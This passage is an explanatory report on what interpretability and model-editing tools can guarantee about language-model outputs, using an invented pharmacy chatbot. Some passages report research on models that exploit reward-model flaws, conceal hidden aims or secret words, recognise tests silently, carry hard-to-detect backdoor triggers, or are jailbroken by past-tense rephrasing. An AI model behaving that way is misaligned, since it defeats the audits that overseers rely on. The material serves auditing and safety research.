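# What interpretability and model-editing tools can guarantee about model outputs

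## The tools, the errors and the kinds of guarantee

Interpretability tools are methods for inspecting and explaining the computation inside an AI model. Model-editing tools change a model's behaviour by altering its internal state or the numbers it learned in training. Researchers built most of these tools to study language models, and developers now also use them to find and reduce false or dangerous answers. How far anyone can rely on the results depends on what the tools can guarantee. A guarantee is a statement about future outputs, with explicit scope and conditions, that one party can hold another to.

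Little yet meets that standard. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, concluded that computer scientists cannot yet give "robust, quantifiable assurances" that a system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. Older safety-critical industries, by contrast, often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds. The review also found that AI systems had generally become more reliable over the previous year, but that no combination of methods made them reliable enough for critical uses.

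An invented case helps show how the guarantees differ. A pharmacy chain licenses a language model from a supplier and uses it as a chatbot on its website. A parent asks how much fever syrup to give a four-year-old. The chatbot answers 10 ml, but the dose on the leaflet is 5 ml.

### How a transformer produces an answer

Nearly all current chatbots run on a transformer, a type of neural network. Software first splits the parent's question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each token, a list of often several thousand numbers. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, the running vector that each layer of the network reads from and adds to.

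A layer makes two additions. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, with h for the residual stream and ℓ for the number of the layer:

h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

Attention moves information between tokens, so "four-year-old" and "syrup", several words apart, can both affect the number in the reply. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a smaller network that works on one token's vector at a time, and researchers have traced much factual recall to it. The model's activations are the lists of numbers it produces at each layer for a particular text.

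Because every step is an addition, the vector at the last layer equals the starting vector plus everything the layers have added to it. This is exact only if we ignore layer normalisation, a rescaling step. Most of the tools depend on this additivity, which lets an analyst measure how much one component contributed, remove that contribution, or add a new one.

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. If "5" has a probability of 0.85 at the point where the amount appears and "10" has 0.12, about one in eight parents who ask the same question will read 10 ml. The software can instead always pick the most probable token, which makes the answer repeatable, but it may still be wrong.

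The weights are the numbers inside the attention and MLP steps. They stay fixed while the model runs and are the same for every customer, whereas activations are new for every text. Developers set the weights by training the model to predict the next token in billions or trillions of examples, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. Further rounds of training reward answers that people prefer or that a program can verify. No engineer types in the dose of a syrup, so there is no line of code to correct when the model gets the dose wrong. Bengio and colleagues add that predicting the next word only partly matches the real aim of an accurate and helpful product.

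### Four families of tool

Some tools are meant to explain an output by showing which internal patterns and components produced it. One example is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few nameable features. Applied to the pharmacy's chatbot, such a tool might trace the 10 ml dose to a component that retrieves doses for older children.

Other tools detect possible errors. A probe, a small classifier that developers train on activations, could raise an alarm when the chatbot's internal state resembles its state during earlier false statements. The alarm does not change the answer unless someone has connected it to an action, such as a rule that sends the parent to a pharmacist.

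Steering changes the model's activations while it runs, usually by adding a steering vector, a direction that shifts behaviour. The supplier could steer the chatbot towards caution about doses. If the supplier stops adding the vector, the old behaviour returns.

Editing changes the weights, so its effect stays in every copy of the edited model. A knowledge edit is meant to replace one stored fact, here the syrup's dose for a four-year-old, and leave everything else unchanged. Unlearning is meant to remove a piece of knowledge or an ability altogether.

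All four need access to the model's internals. A pharmacy that rents the model through an online interface cannot run any of them, so it depends on what the supplier does and reports. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a barrier to practical use. It also cites a benchmark on which plain written instructions and ordinary further training often steered models better than interpretability methods did, so using a more sophisticated tool does not by itself make a supplier's product better.

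### Inaccurate is not the same as harmful

Inaccuracy and harm are different kinds of error. If the chatbot gives the wrong year for the syrup's launch, nobody is harmed, but it can do harm by correctly stating a dangerous dose to someone who intends to take it. The 10 ml answer is inaccurate and may be harmful, depending on the child and on what the parent does next. To rule out either kind of error, a program needs a definition it can check, and both definitions have problems.

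Whether an output counts as accurate depends on what it is checked against. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that is shown the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street" and asked where Holmes lives. The model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone testing summaries would mark the reply wrong because it contradicts the source, while someone testing general knowledge would mark it right. The paper proposes making three choices explicit: a reference that fixes what counts as true, a view that fixes which part of the reference the model can see, and a policy for conflicts between sources. Each claim in an output is then true, false or unknown, and the output is a hallucination if at least one claim is false.

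The pharmacy has to choose what to check answers against, since the leaflet and the national guidelines may differ, and the parent may have typed in what a doctor advised last week. Someone must also decide how to split a chatty paragraph into separate claims. Liu and colleagues accept that open-ended questions have no complete reference, and recommend a bounded one with a version number, such as a set of clinical guidelines. The program can then check whether an answer agrees with the guidelines, but it will pass an answer that repeats a misprint in them.

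Harm is harder to specify because it depends on what happens after the text appears. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that a formal rule against harming people needs a definition of harm, a definition of causation and a model of how the world responds to the system's actions. Proposals exist for both definitions, but neither is easy to formalise in general. Young goes further in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, using information theory to argue that any specification of an external, ambiguous concept like harm is necessarily incomplete. Even if that is right, a program can still check narrow substitutes such as "Never display a dose above the highest one on the leaflet". But if the leaflet allows 10 ml for a ten-year-old, an answer telling the parent of the four-year-old to give 10 ml would obey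 the rule.

Measurements of harm have a similar gap. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions, but this figure doesn't measure how many patients would have come to harm.

### From proof to best effort

Statements about a model's errors come in four main strengths. For the chatbot they might read as follows.

| Kind | What the supplier could state | What it depends on |
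|---|---|---|
| Proof for every input | No reply to any question will display a dose above the highest one on the leaflet. | The checking software runs on every reply, and its copy of the leaflet is correct. |
| Statistical bound | At most 1 in 200 dosing questions receives a wrong dose, at 95% confidence. | Future questions come from the same population as the test questions. |
| Measured improvement | After an edit, wrong doses on a fixed set of 500 questions fell from 30 to 10. | Nothing further, since it describes a past test. |
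| Best effort | The supplier tests the chatbot and corrects errors it learns of. | The supplier's diligence. |

A proof is the strongest kind of guarantee because it covers even questions nobody has thought of, but it always depends on what is specified and assumed. Dalrymple and colleagues define it as a proof that the system meets a specification for all inputs, given a mathematical model of the world around it. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) divides verification into five levels, from simulation up to theorem proving, and separates bounded proofs from unbounded ones. A bounded proof for the chatbot might cover only conversations of up to ten messages.

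A 2024 post, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, observes that drones do not come with proofs that they cannot crash, nor DNA synthesis machines with proofs that they cannot make smallpox. It argues that such proofs would be valuable enough to exist already if they were practical. This argument is strongest against claims about the physical world. Proving which numbers will appear on a screen requires much less, though it also guarantees less.

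Statistical bounds don't provide certainty, but they can be applied more widely. *Lumos* (2025), a framework for certifying language-model systems, describes the usual procedure, which is to draw N prompts independently and at random from a stated distribution, count the k acceptable responses, and use N and k to compute an interval that contains the true rate at a chosen level of confidence. If a chatbot answered all 600 sampled dosing questions acceptably, the result would support the supplier's figure of 1 wrong dose in 200. At 40,000 such questions a month, that rate would still allow 200 wrong doses a month.

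The top two kinds of guarantee can also be combined. *BEAVER* (2025), a verifier for language models, computes bounds that are certain for any single prompt, then samples prompts to reach a statistical conclusion about a distribution of them. Such bounds can certify that a model is bad as well as that it is good. In a privacy test, *BEAVER* found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial contexts were risky for each of the five models examined.

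Most published results about interpretability and editing tools are measured improvements. *Controllable AI* (2026) contrasts a benchmark score, which describes typical behaviour on a fixed test that developers can overfit or game, with a certificate, which holds for any distribution of prompts and includes the conditions under which it can fail. A proof fits that description of a certificate, but a bound of the *Lumos* kind depends on one distribution of prompts. Unlike a benchmark score, the bound comes with a stated distribution and margin of error. Barez and colleagues note that benchmark questions also leak into training data, where even one copy can inflate the score.

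A promise of best effort covers the supplier's conduct but not how often the chatbot will be wrong. Even extensive effort can miss problems. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail over several months, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of release.

Only a proof or a statistical bound, then, guarantees performance. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) sets the same two kinds of guarantee as the aim of research on safety by design, which seeks systems that meet their specification either with certainty or with a guaranteed probability.

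### When the questions change

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a tool is tested on and the inputs it receives in use. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in. Its failure rate is then probably below one per million miles of the same kind of driving. If other motorists get used to such cars and begin to drive aggressively around them, that estimate may no longer hold, even though the car hasn't changed.

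The pharmacy's supplier might have tested on typed English questions in spring. In winter, parents dictate their questions, some of them in other languages, and ask about a cold remedy that was not on sale during the tests. Even small differences can matter, as Bengio and colleagues report that putting a harmful request in the past tense was enough to bypass some models' safety training.

Interpretability tools are vulnerable to the same problem, and they can fail silently. Barez and colleagues note that a steering vector raises no error when it stops working. The pharmacy would go on believing that the chatbot was cautious about doses until someone checked its answers.

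A proof that covers every input still holds when users ask different questions, but it may no longer prevent harm if the facts behind it change. Suppose the chain starts selling the syrup at double strength. Every reply still stays within the old limit in millilitres, but a child can now receive twice the intended amount of the drug.

### A promise to pay

The supplier could instead promise to reimburse the pharmacy for claims over wrong doses, up to one year's fees. The pharmacy can hold the supplier to this promise too, but it only covers money and doesn't prevent the child from being given 10 ml. If a family's claim costs 200,000 dollars and the limit is 50,000, the supplier pays a quarter of the loss and the pharmacy pays the rest.

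A supplier can promise to pay for its chatbot's errors without using any interpretability tools, by estimating the payouts and adding them to the price. It can also prove a property of its software, yet sign a contract that offers no remedy if the proof relies on a leaflet that is wrong. How often the chatbot errs is therefore a separate question from who pays for the errors, and a good answer to one is not evidence about the other.

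They do affect each other indirectly, because a company that pays for errors has a reason to prevent them. Bengio and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which many harms from AI fall on third parties, so developers may have too little incentive to reduce them. They add that liability is harder to assign when a model's outputs are difficult to explain.

### Finding a mechanism and ruling one out

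Suppose an analyst suspects that some component of the model mixes up children's doses. If she finds one, switches it off and sees the wrong answer disappear, that one case is good evidence that the component matters. To show that the model contains no such component, she would have to examine everything that could cause the mix-up, with a method that could not overlook it.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) states the asymmetry formally. Let φ(s) be the model's internal representation of an input s, and let p be the tool that reads it. If p(φ(s₁)) ≠ p(φ(s₂)), then φ(s₁) ≠ φ(s₂). Different readings therefore prove that the representations differ, but equal readings do not prove that they are the same. Suppose s₁ is a question about a four-year-old and s₂ is the same question about a ten-year-old. If the readings are equal, the model may not represent the difference in age, or it may represent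 it and the tool has merged the two cases. Equal readings rule out a difference only if the tool loses no information from the representation.

Existing tools leave out much of a model's computation. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computation and reports finding no circuit for deception (a circuit is a set of connected components that together produce a behaviour). The circuit may be in the other 70%. Any such claim therefore depends on coverage, the share of the computation examined, and they recommend claiming only that a search of named components found nothing. Even full coverage might not rule out a deception circuit if the team studied a simplified stand-in for the model, as sparse autoencoders require. Two networks can produce the same outputs through different internal mechanisms, so the original may contain a mechanism that the stand-in lacks.

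Testing a model from the outside can reveal an ability but can never show that the ability is missing. For that reason, Barez and colleagues count verifying absence among the tasks that most need a look inside the model. Current methods do this badly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly says that interpretability may detect deception but does not certify its absence. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists as an open question whether analysing a model's mechanisms can prove that it lacks a dangerous capability. Verifying absence may be infeasible in the worst case, because an attacker can plant a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing it, as Dalrymple and colleagues note.

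Most of the assurances a pharmacy wants are claims of absence, such as that the model will give no wrong doses or dangerous advice. After a careful study of the model's internals, the supplier can truthfully report that it found and removed one cause of wrong doses, but it cannot determine from the study how many other causes remain.

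## Tools that explain what a model is computing

An analyst who wants to know why the pharmacy's chatbot answered 10 ml can choose between three main tools. A sparse autoencoder splits an activation into features that people can name. Circuit tracing traces how such features lead to an answer, and a natural language autoencoder translates an activation into English. Each method trains a second network to reproduce part of what the model does, so each explanation depends on how closely that network matches the model.

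### Sparse autoencoders

A single number in an activation rarely has one clear meaning. Under the superposition hypothesis, a model represents each concept as a direction, and the directions overlap slightly, so the model can represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions. A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover those directions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model, after earlier work on much smaller networks.

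The autoencoder has two parts. Its encoder takes an activation x and computes a strength for each feature i:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a feature is either off or has a positive strength. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant c:

x̂ = c + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts both parts to make this loss as small as possible:

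‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The other term is a penalty on active features, and λ sets its size.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, (3, 4), and the autoencoder has three features. "Fever syrup" has the direction (1, 0), "small child" has (0, 1), and "syrup dose for a small child" has (0.6, 0.8). The activation equals 3 times "fever syrup" plus 4 times "small child", but it also equals 5 times the combined feature. Both versions reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the penalty is 7λ for the pair and 5λ for the single feature, so training favours the single feature.

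Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, an average of fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which left roughly 12 million in use.

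The features that training produces have no labels, so a person or another model reads the passages on which a feature is most active and writes one. Templeton and colleagues labelled one feature "Golden Gate Bridge" and found that it was also active on pictures of the bridge, although they had trained the autoencoder only on text. They had Claude 3 Opus rate how well passages matched a label on a scale from 0 to 3, and showed that changing a feature's strength could change the model's output in line with the label. They also found features related to deception, but warned against concluding much from their existence, because a model can represent the concept of lying without lying.

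The features depend on the autoencoder as well as the model. Barez and colleagues report that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features. A larger autoencoder may split a feature for "bank" into "investment bank" and "river bank". A specific feature can also absorb part of a general one, which then stays off when it should be active. In the syrup example, "fever syrup" has a strength of zero even though the question is about fever syrup, so an alarm tied to that feature would miss the question. Barez and colleagues advise treating a set of features as one workable approximation among several.

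### Tracing a circuit through a replacement model

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation at one point in the model. In 2025, Anthropic researchers developed a method to explain how features combine into an answer. It replaces the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a more readable network that predicts the MLPs' outputs from a small number of active features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

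As Barez and colleagues describe it, the analysis of a single prompt then goes as follows.

1. The software runs the original model and saves its attention patterns and normalisation factors.
2. It runs the replacement model with those saved values. At each layer it adds a correction for whatever the transcoder got wrong, so the activations match the original exactly.
3. It calculates how much each active feature contributes directly to each later feature. This is the strength of the earlier feature, multiplied by how closely its output lines up with the direction that the later feature reads. With attention and normalisation fixed, these contributions simply add up.
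4. It removes weak links, and people or other models label the features that remain. The result is an attribution graph.

The graph is a hypothesis until someone tests it by intervening in the original model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) recounts the best-known example. Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and in the graph, a feature for Texas became active before the answer "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and put in one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the graph because the original model could have given an answer that contradicted it.

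The corrections force the exact match in the second step, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks. In one test on a fairly small model of 18 layers, the replacement without the saved values and the corrections had the same most likely next token as the original on only about half of the prompts. The graph also does not explain attention. If the chatbot gave 10 ml because it attended to the leaflet's line for ten-year-olds, the graph could show that line's effect on the answer but not why the model attended to it.

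Tracing also takes a lot of computation. Barez and colleagues estimate that training transcoders for Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small open model, takes about 3,844 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. Doubling the number of layers nearly quadruples the number of transcoder weights. Each graph then takes considerable human work to interpret.

### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026 Anthropic introduced a method that produces readable text directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) starts with two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation in the place where a word's vector would normally go and writes a description of four or five short passages. The other, the reconstructor, predicts the activation from the description alone.

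The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (reconstruction error ÷ error from always guessing the average activation)

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the round trip through English gives 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. A perfect reconstruction scores 1.

Training has two stages. In the first, Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes what a model would probably focus on to predict the next word. Both copies learn from these guesses, which brings the FVE to about 0.3 to 0.4. In the second, the copies train together. The verbaliser writes descriptions and gets a higher reward when the reconstructor recovers the activation more accurately from them, and the reconstructor learns to improve its accuracy. A penalty keeps the verbaliser's style close to that of the first stage. The final autoencoders reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

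The reward does not require a description to be true or even readable. In early experiments without the first stage, some runs degenerated into garbled text while their FVE went up.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the method on three Claude models, using five tasks where they could anticipate what an activation contained. The descriptions became more informative during training, though some gains were small, such as a rise in accuracy from 83% to 86% on a classification task for Claude Opus 4.6. To check whether the descriptions contained a hidden code shared by the two copies, the team paraphrased them, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

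The researchers also tested for a causal link. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the line break contained a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit-related words to mouse-related ones, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead, but only about half the time.

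### What the audits found

Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to the wrong language long before the answer began, and often before anything in the prompt suggested it. The researchers suspected faulty training examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language, and they then found such examples in the data. This is the most convincing of the cases because the researchers could confirm the hypothesis in the training data, without relying on the descriptions.

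In another case, Opus 4.6 was told to use a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this account, since a feature for "ends in 91" outweighed one for "ends in 92".

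In the audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that the model represented a situation as a test without saying so in its output. They counted a transcript if any of 50 randomly chosen tokens had a description with such signs. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives rates of 16% on a test of destructive coding, 26% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and less than 1% in ordinary conversations. The rate generally fell when the researchers made the tests more realistic, and it changed as expected when they steered the model towards or away from awareness of testing.

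They caution that the percentages are only useful for comparisons. On a test involving blackmail, the method detected awareness less often than the model openly expressed it. Šekrst and Geld add that the activations might instead represent another difference between tests and real use, such as artificial wording, which would produce the same pattern. The audit therefore shows that the model distinguishes the two situations, but it is weaker evidence that the model believes it is being tested.

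In a more controlled trial, the team used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers. Its training data included synthetic documents about an invented research paper that listed 52 of these flaws, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the common cause of the model's odd habits. Without access to the training data, the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools.

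This is a clear improvement, but the agent still failed in at least 85% of its attempts. If an audit of this kind found no hidden aim, that would be poor evidence that the model has none. The choice of layer also mattered, since an autoencoder trained at a later layer revealed individual habits but not their common cause. When the agent could search only the part of the training data that contained the documents about the invented paper, it did well without the new tool.

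Later results are similarly mixed. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used the tool to compare models before and after extra training. The tool recovered the secret word from most models trained to conceal one, but did not match the best existing methods at detecting emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task leads to harmful behaviour more broadly. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which activation-reading tools did not help agents predict how a model would behave in altered situations, compared with reading transcripts alone.

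### Invented details

The descriptions that natural language autoencoders produce often contain false claims. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one autoencoder generated a false claim that the passage mentioned a specific source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) gives Anthropic's accuracy figures for the Opus 4.6 autoencoder as 64% for claims about a passage's theme, 28% for named entities and 24% for details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for general themes and place more trust in claims that recur across neighbouring tokens.

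More training does not reduce the rate of false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly flat, although deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Lek, Xia and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved (*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, 2026). In the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models, the source text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the claims. The descriptions as a whole were still informative, since a separate model given only the descriptions could pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time.

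Zhang and Turner tested whether an autoencoder could score well even if its descriptions were false. They trained one autoencoder normally and started training another on descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. The normal one reached an FVE of 0.70 and the other reached 0.68, even though 99.3% of the second one's claims were still implausible at the end. One likely reason is that even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which alone may be enough for a fairly good reconstruction. The experiment used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and only 7.6% of the normal autoencoder's claims were plausible, which made it much less accurate than Anthropic's.

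Lek and colleagues identify a further weakness in the reward itself. Activations in this method all have length 1, so the smallest average error that a reconstructor can achieve after reading a description z is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is the average of all the activations that fit the description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out half of the options, but left and right still average to zero. The best error is 2 with or without it, so the verbaliser earns nothing for a true and useful statement. Lek and colleagues changed the task so that the reconstructor also sees a noisy copy of the activation, which makes such partial information valuable. This kept much of the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported claims.

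The method has other limits that better rewards may not remove. The verbaliser is a full language model, so it may infer things that the activation does not contain. Some information, such as the trigger for a hidden backdoor, may also be impossible to put into words. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so describing every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

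### Three inferences that fail

If a tool reconstructs a model's activations well, its intermediate code contains enough information to recover them, but the tool may not have found the model's real computation. Šekrst and Geld distinguish identifying a state from explaining it, much as an order number identifies a parcel without describing its contents. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) finds that changing a claim may affect the reconstructor without affecting the model equally. Sparse autoencoders have the same weakness, since they can reconstruct an activation through a different computation from the one the model used.

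A circuit that is sufficient for a behaviour may also be incomplete. Barez and colleagues measure sufficiency by disabling everything outside the circuit, and necessity by disabling the circuit itself:

sufficiency = performance with only the circuit ÷ normal performance

necessity = 1 − (performance without the circuit ÷ normal performance)

Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot normally gives the right dose on 90% of test questions. With only the circuit working, it gets 81% right, so sufficiency is 0.9. With the circuit disabled, it still gets 60% right, so necessity is only 0.33. Other parts of the model can evidently produce many of the right doses too, and they may make different mistakes. If a parent gives the child's weight in pounds, the model might use some of those parts instead. Barez and colleagues say that circuits typically explain 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour.

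A plausible label also does not show that a feature affects the model's output. A feature called "children's doses" might be active whenever a question mentions a child's age, yet have no effect on the number in the answer. Analysts usually judge a label by how well it predicts when the feature is active, and Šekrst and Geld point out that a label for something merely correlated with the feature can pass this test. To find out whether the feature affects the answer, an analyst has to switch it off and on, and check that unrelated answers stay the same. An analyst can also make the opposite mistake, since a feature with a harmless label may contribute to harmful behaviour.

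### A careful explanation revised twice

Even thorough work on small networks can leave more than one plausible explanation of how they work. A mathematical group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third, such as adding hours on a clock or doing one card shuffle after another. Researchers trained networks to predict the results of such combinations and tried to work out what method the networks had learned.

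Chughtai and colleagues proposed in 2023 that the networks used representation theory, in which each element corresponds to a matrix and combining elements means multiplying their matrices. In 2024 Stander and colleagues argued for an account based on cosets, equal-sized blocks that a group can be divided into. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, note that both accounts seemed valid for the same model, although their mechanisms were inconsistent. According to Barez and colleagues, Wu and colleagues then showed that both accounts were incomplete and offered a broader one that covers them.

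Experts disagreed about the mechanism even though the networks were tiny compared with a commercial chatbot and the task had an exact mathematical definition. A single account of how a chatbot picks a dose therefore deserves caution, even if it is convincing.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest criteria for choosing between rival explanations. A good one should be simple and should predict results that were not available when its authors devised it. It should also be hard to vary, which they define as being at a local maximum of

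log(accuracy) − complexity

An analyst should not be able to improve an explanation of what a model is computing by making a small change, once any added complexity counts against it. One review favours compact proofs, which turn an explanation into a mathematical bound on the model's performance. These criteria give reasons to prefer one explanation over another, but they do not prove that it is correct.

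### Whether the features are useful

An imperfect explanation could still help with a practical task, such as detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary probes did this better than detectors built from sparse autoencoder features, especially on prompts unlike the training examples. The team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

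Later findings suggest a narrower use for sparse autoencoders. Barez and colleagues recommend them for exploring which features exist, and recommend probes and other supervised methods when an analyst already knows which concept to look for. They add that better reconstruction does not reliably improve results on practical tasks. In Anthropic's auditing trial, sparse autoencoders did not reliably raise the success rate, because they revealed features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the habits' common cause. Researchers are still developing the method, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a variant, published in June, that works with averages over whole turns of a conversation.

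### Reading neurons directly

Sparse autoencoders may also be solving a smaller problem than researchers thought. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that people can understand most individual neurons without a second network. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped produce the early evidence for superposition and now believes the field misread it.

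That evidence came largely from InceptionV1, an image model in which one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata attributes the model's confusing late layers to flaws in its design and to weak tools. With later design improvements, and no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. Responses that seemed unrelated had often developed from one another during training. For example, one language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself".

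Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the units examined in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, though in a different model and with older tools.

The essay presents this as a working hypothesis. Its percentages come from preliminary audits and depend on how strong an activation must be to count and on what counts as one job. If the estimates hold up, analysts could study the model directly, without worrying about whether a sparse autoencoder matches it. They would still need to test how each neuron affects the output and how neurons work together. The unexplained share could also matter, since 3% of a million neurons is 30,000.

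### Reporting what was examined

With any tool, the value of a search that finds nothing depends on how much it covered. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues therefore recommend that every report state the fraction of behaviours, features or computation examined and the limits of the tools. In their example, the analyst claims only to have found no deception circuit among the top 10% of components and connections by estimated influence.

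They also define coverage for a behaviour as the share of inputs on which changing the identified components alters the result by at least a chosen amount. If switching off a circuit changes the chatbot's answer by at least that amount on 410 of 500 dosing questions, the circuit's coverage is 82% on that set. The other 90 questions need a separate explanation.

Such percentages are easy to confuse. A sparse autoencoder that explains 65% of the variance in one layer's activations has not explained 65% of the model's computation, and a circuit that covers 82% of the test questions may include only a small part of the network. Anyone reporting such a figure therefore has to say what it is a percentage of.

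The supplier might reasonably tell the pharmacy, "We examined the 1,000 features most active on questions about children's doses, and found none that confuses age groups." It should also say how it chose the features and whether it tested their effects in the original model. Barez and colleagues also want such findings checked against tests of the model's behaviour, including deliberate attempts to make it fail, and against formal verification where possible. Without that evidence, the supplier can report only that it found no such feature among those it examined.

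## Detectors that read a model's internal state

A supplier that cannot explain every wrong dose may still be able to flag many of them with a probe, a classifier trained on the model's activations. Suppliers can also use probes to look for harmful requests and false statements. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers began using probes widely in the mid-2010s to test whether a layer's activations contained information such as a sentence's length or a word's grammatical category. Developers now use them to flag problems, and Google runs some in Gemini, its main AI model.

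### Building a linear probe

To build a probe for the pharmacy, the supplier could collect several thousand of the chatbot's statements about medicines and ask pharmacists to mark each one as true or false. It would then run the model on each statement and save the activation h at a chosen layer. The simplest design, a linear probe, turns h into a score between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

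Here w contains one number for each number in the activation, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b, but not the model's own weights, so that false statements score close to 1 and true ones close to 0.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and training produces w = (2, −1) and b = −1. For a statement with the activation (2, 1), the sum is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, which σ turns into a score of 0.88. For a statement with the activation (1, 2), the sum is 2 − 2 − 1 = −1, and the score is 0.27. If the supplier sets the threshold at 0.5, the probe flags only the first statement.

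The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds little computation and can score every token as the model writes it. But a probe can learn any pattern that separates the two groups of training examples, even an irrelevant one. If most of the false statements in the training set were about cough syrup, the probe might partly detect mentions of cough syrup. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) describes a lie detector that relied mainly on whether a response was true, but also partly on irrelevant patterns, so the researchers could fool it with an example they wrote by hand.

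### Right and wrong alarms

Two rates describe a probe's performance at a given threshold. The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of false statements it flags. The false positive rate is the share of true statements it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

The AUC (area under the curve) summarises performance over all thresholds. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it as

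AUC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

where S⁺ is the score of a randomly chosen false statement and S⁻ the score of a randomly chosen true one. If two false statements score 0.9 and 0.4, and two true ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the false statement has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

None of these measures depends on how common false statements are, but the share of alarms that are right does. Suppose 2% of the chatbot's statements are false, and a probe catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones. In 10,000 statements, the results would be:

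| | False statements | True statements |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 |
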